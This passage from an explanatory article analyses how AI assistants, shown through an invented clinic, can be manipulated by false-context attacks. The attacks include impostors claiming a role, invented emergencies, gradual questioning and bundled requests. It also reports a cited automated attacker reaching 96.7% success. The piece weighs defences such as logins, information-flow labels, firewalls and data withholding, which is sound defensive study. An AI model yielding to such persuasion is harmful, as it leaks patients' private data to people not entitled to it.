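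At the clinic, an activation filter could catch a caller who gradually draws out a patient's diagnosis that her role doesn't entitle her to. But Das and Fioretto assume that the assistant knows or can infer her role. If an impostor and the treating doctor have identical conversations with the assistant, the model enters the same state and the filter returns the same score, so the filter must block both or neither.

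### The limit on defences that read only the message

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on a false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. The limit they describe applies to instructions, training and activation filters.

The first part of the argument is that an attacker can lie about any parameter of the information flow, such as the recipient or the patient's consent, and that an assistant that rejects all such claims also rejects the true ones. The second is that even if the assistant gets every parameter right, an attacker can argue that an exception is justified. In one example, an e-mail asks an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to get the confirmation.

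Their proof for indistinguishable cases, in which the two error rates always add up to 1, extends to evidence that separates people imperfectly. A standard result in statistics gives the limit:

lowest possible sum of the two error rates = 1 − *d*

The first error rate is the share of honest people the assistant refuses, and the second is the share of impostors it serves. The quantity *d* measures how differently honest people and impostors behave. When the evidence is a pass-or-fail test, *d* is the difference between their pass rates. The table applies this to the invented clinic figures from earlier.

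| Evidence | Doctors who pass | Impostors who pass | *d* | Lowest sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Security questions | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 65% |
| Login | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 2% |

Reasoning about a message cannot increase *d*, because it adds no evidence about who wrote the message. Better models, longer reasoning and activation filters can only bring the assistant closer to the limit, but they are still worthwhile. Training or instructions could prevent the errors an assistant makes when it ignores a sender's address, as GPT-4.1 mini often did in Zhang and Yang's simulation. The assistant can also learn to resist flattery and pressure without turning away anyone entitled to the result, because neither has any bearing on who is entitled.

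The argument is that some successful attack exists, not that attacks usually succeed. In practice, an attacker who can adapt may find one quickly. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker repeatedly revise the context it presented to an e-mail assistant, the attacker succeeded 96.7% of the time. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The test measured unauthorised actions, not leaks of private data. In another of their tests, a message combined several requests, and permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. A stranger could exploit this by asking the clinic for a test result and an ordinary appointment in the same message.

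The argument rests on three assumptions, and a defence avoids its conclusion by making one of them false. The first is that the attacker can present everything an honest person would, which a login prevents. The second is that the assistant has no other way to check the claim, which is false if it can contact the patient. The third is that some requests of the same kind should be granted. If the clinic decides never to give out test results by chat, the assistant is right to refuse every such request, but the service is less convenient for patients.

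A login can confirm that a user is a receptionist, but she can still invent an emergency that seems to justify an exception. To guard against this, the clinic needs either a rule that the assistant cannot waive or a person who can look into the emergency.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control puts such a rule into ordinary software. When the clinic's database releases a test result, the system attaches a label listing who may receive it, here the patient and the treating doctor. Anything the assistant writes after reading the result inherits the label. Before a message leaves, a program checks whether the label lists the recipient's account and blocks the message if it doesn't. The stranger therefore doesn't receive the result even if her story persuades the assistant.

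This also stops gradual questioning. The answer to "Does she need to fast?" gets the same label as the diagnosis, because the assistant wrote it after reading the record. But so does everything else the assistant writes afterwards, so the program may block even a reply about opening hours. The clinic can reduce this problem by answering general questions in a separate session where the assistant never reads patient files.

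The method avoids the impossibility argument only if the labels and the recipient's identity come from outside the conversation. If a language model assigns the labels or grants exceptions after reading the stranger's message, the method is vulnerable to persuasion again.

Das and Fioretto tested a related design, "agentic network firewalls", in which language models derive rules from earlier conversations and then use them to filter incoming messages, data and replies. Only 2.5% of the attacks in the insurance scenario got through, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100% to 0% because the data firewall also removed details the insurer needed. The researchers had a rival method and tested one configuration of the firewalls, so better rules might do less harm. The firewalls also took an average of 2.82 seconds per query and over 60 gigabytes of memory, which makes them impractical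 for most small clinics.

Comparing labels in ordinary code needs almost no computing power and does not depend on the model's size. The studies discussed here do not measure how well strict labels stop persuasion attacks on private data, or how many legitimate requests they block. The case for them is based on how they work, and software errors or wrong labels could still cause leaks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a strict barrier can stop an agent from doing its job. For example, an e-mail might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. A system that stops outside messages from affecting the agent's actions would ignore the approval even when it is real. The clinic would have the same problem with a referral letter that truthfully records a patient's consent. The clinic needs a way to confirm the consent and enter it in a trusted record, for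 example by having a staff member phone the patient and then update the list of permitted recipients.

### Withholding data the task does not need

The assistant cannot disclose a test result it never receives. AirGapAgent, the design mentioned at the start, applies this by giving an assistant only the data its task requires. A visitor who opens the clinic's chat without logging in would reach an assistant that has the opening hours and free appointments but no patient records. She could not get a test result from it even if she claimed to be the doctor, pleaded an emergency or asked a hundred small questions.

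The benefit multiplies with whatever resistance the model has:

leakage rate = chance that the data is present × chance that the model leaks it when present

Suppose an assistant leaks a result in 30% of attacks when it has access to that result. If mistakes in the selection step give it access in only 2% of attacks, the leakage rate falls to 0.6%. The size of the model then matters much less, so this defence is well suited to small models.

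The selection of records must not depend on the attacker's message. If a language model reads a stranger's story and then decides which records the task needs, the stranger can persuade it that the task needs the test result. The clinic can avoid this by deciding in advance which data each type of task needs, and choosing the task from the login or page the visitor used.

In the audit by Das and colleagues, withholding details the insurer did not need would have protected the patients' family medical history. But the insurer did need their current conditions, and one detail can reveal another, as an antidepressant prescription revealed a patient's depression. Withholding cannot prevent such inferences when the task requires the revealing detail.

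People whose needs the clinic did not foresee go without help. Das and Fioretto's tests of firewalls show how much help can be lost when the selection is too strict. A daughter who asks about her father's medicine through the public chat gets no answer, even if he has agreed, so the clinic needs staff who can take over such requests.

Some tasks need the whole record. An assistant that summarises a patient's history for the treating doctor has to read the diagnosis, and it may also read letters from outside the clinic that contain false claims of consent. The clinic can limit where the summary goes by attaching a label that allows delivery only to the doctor's account.
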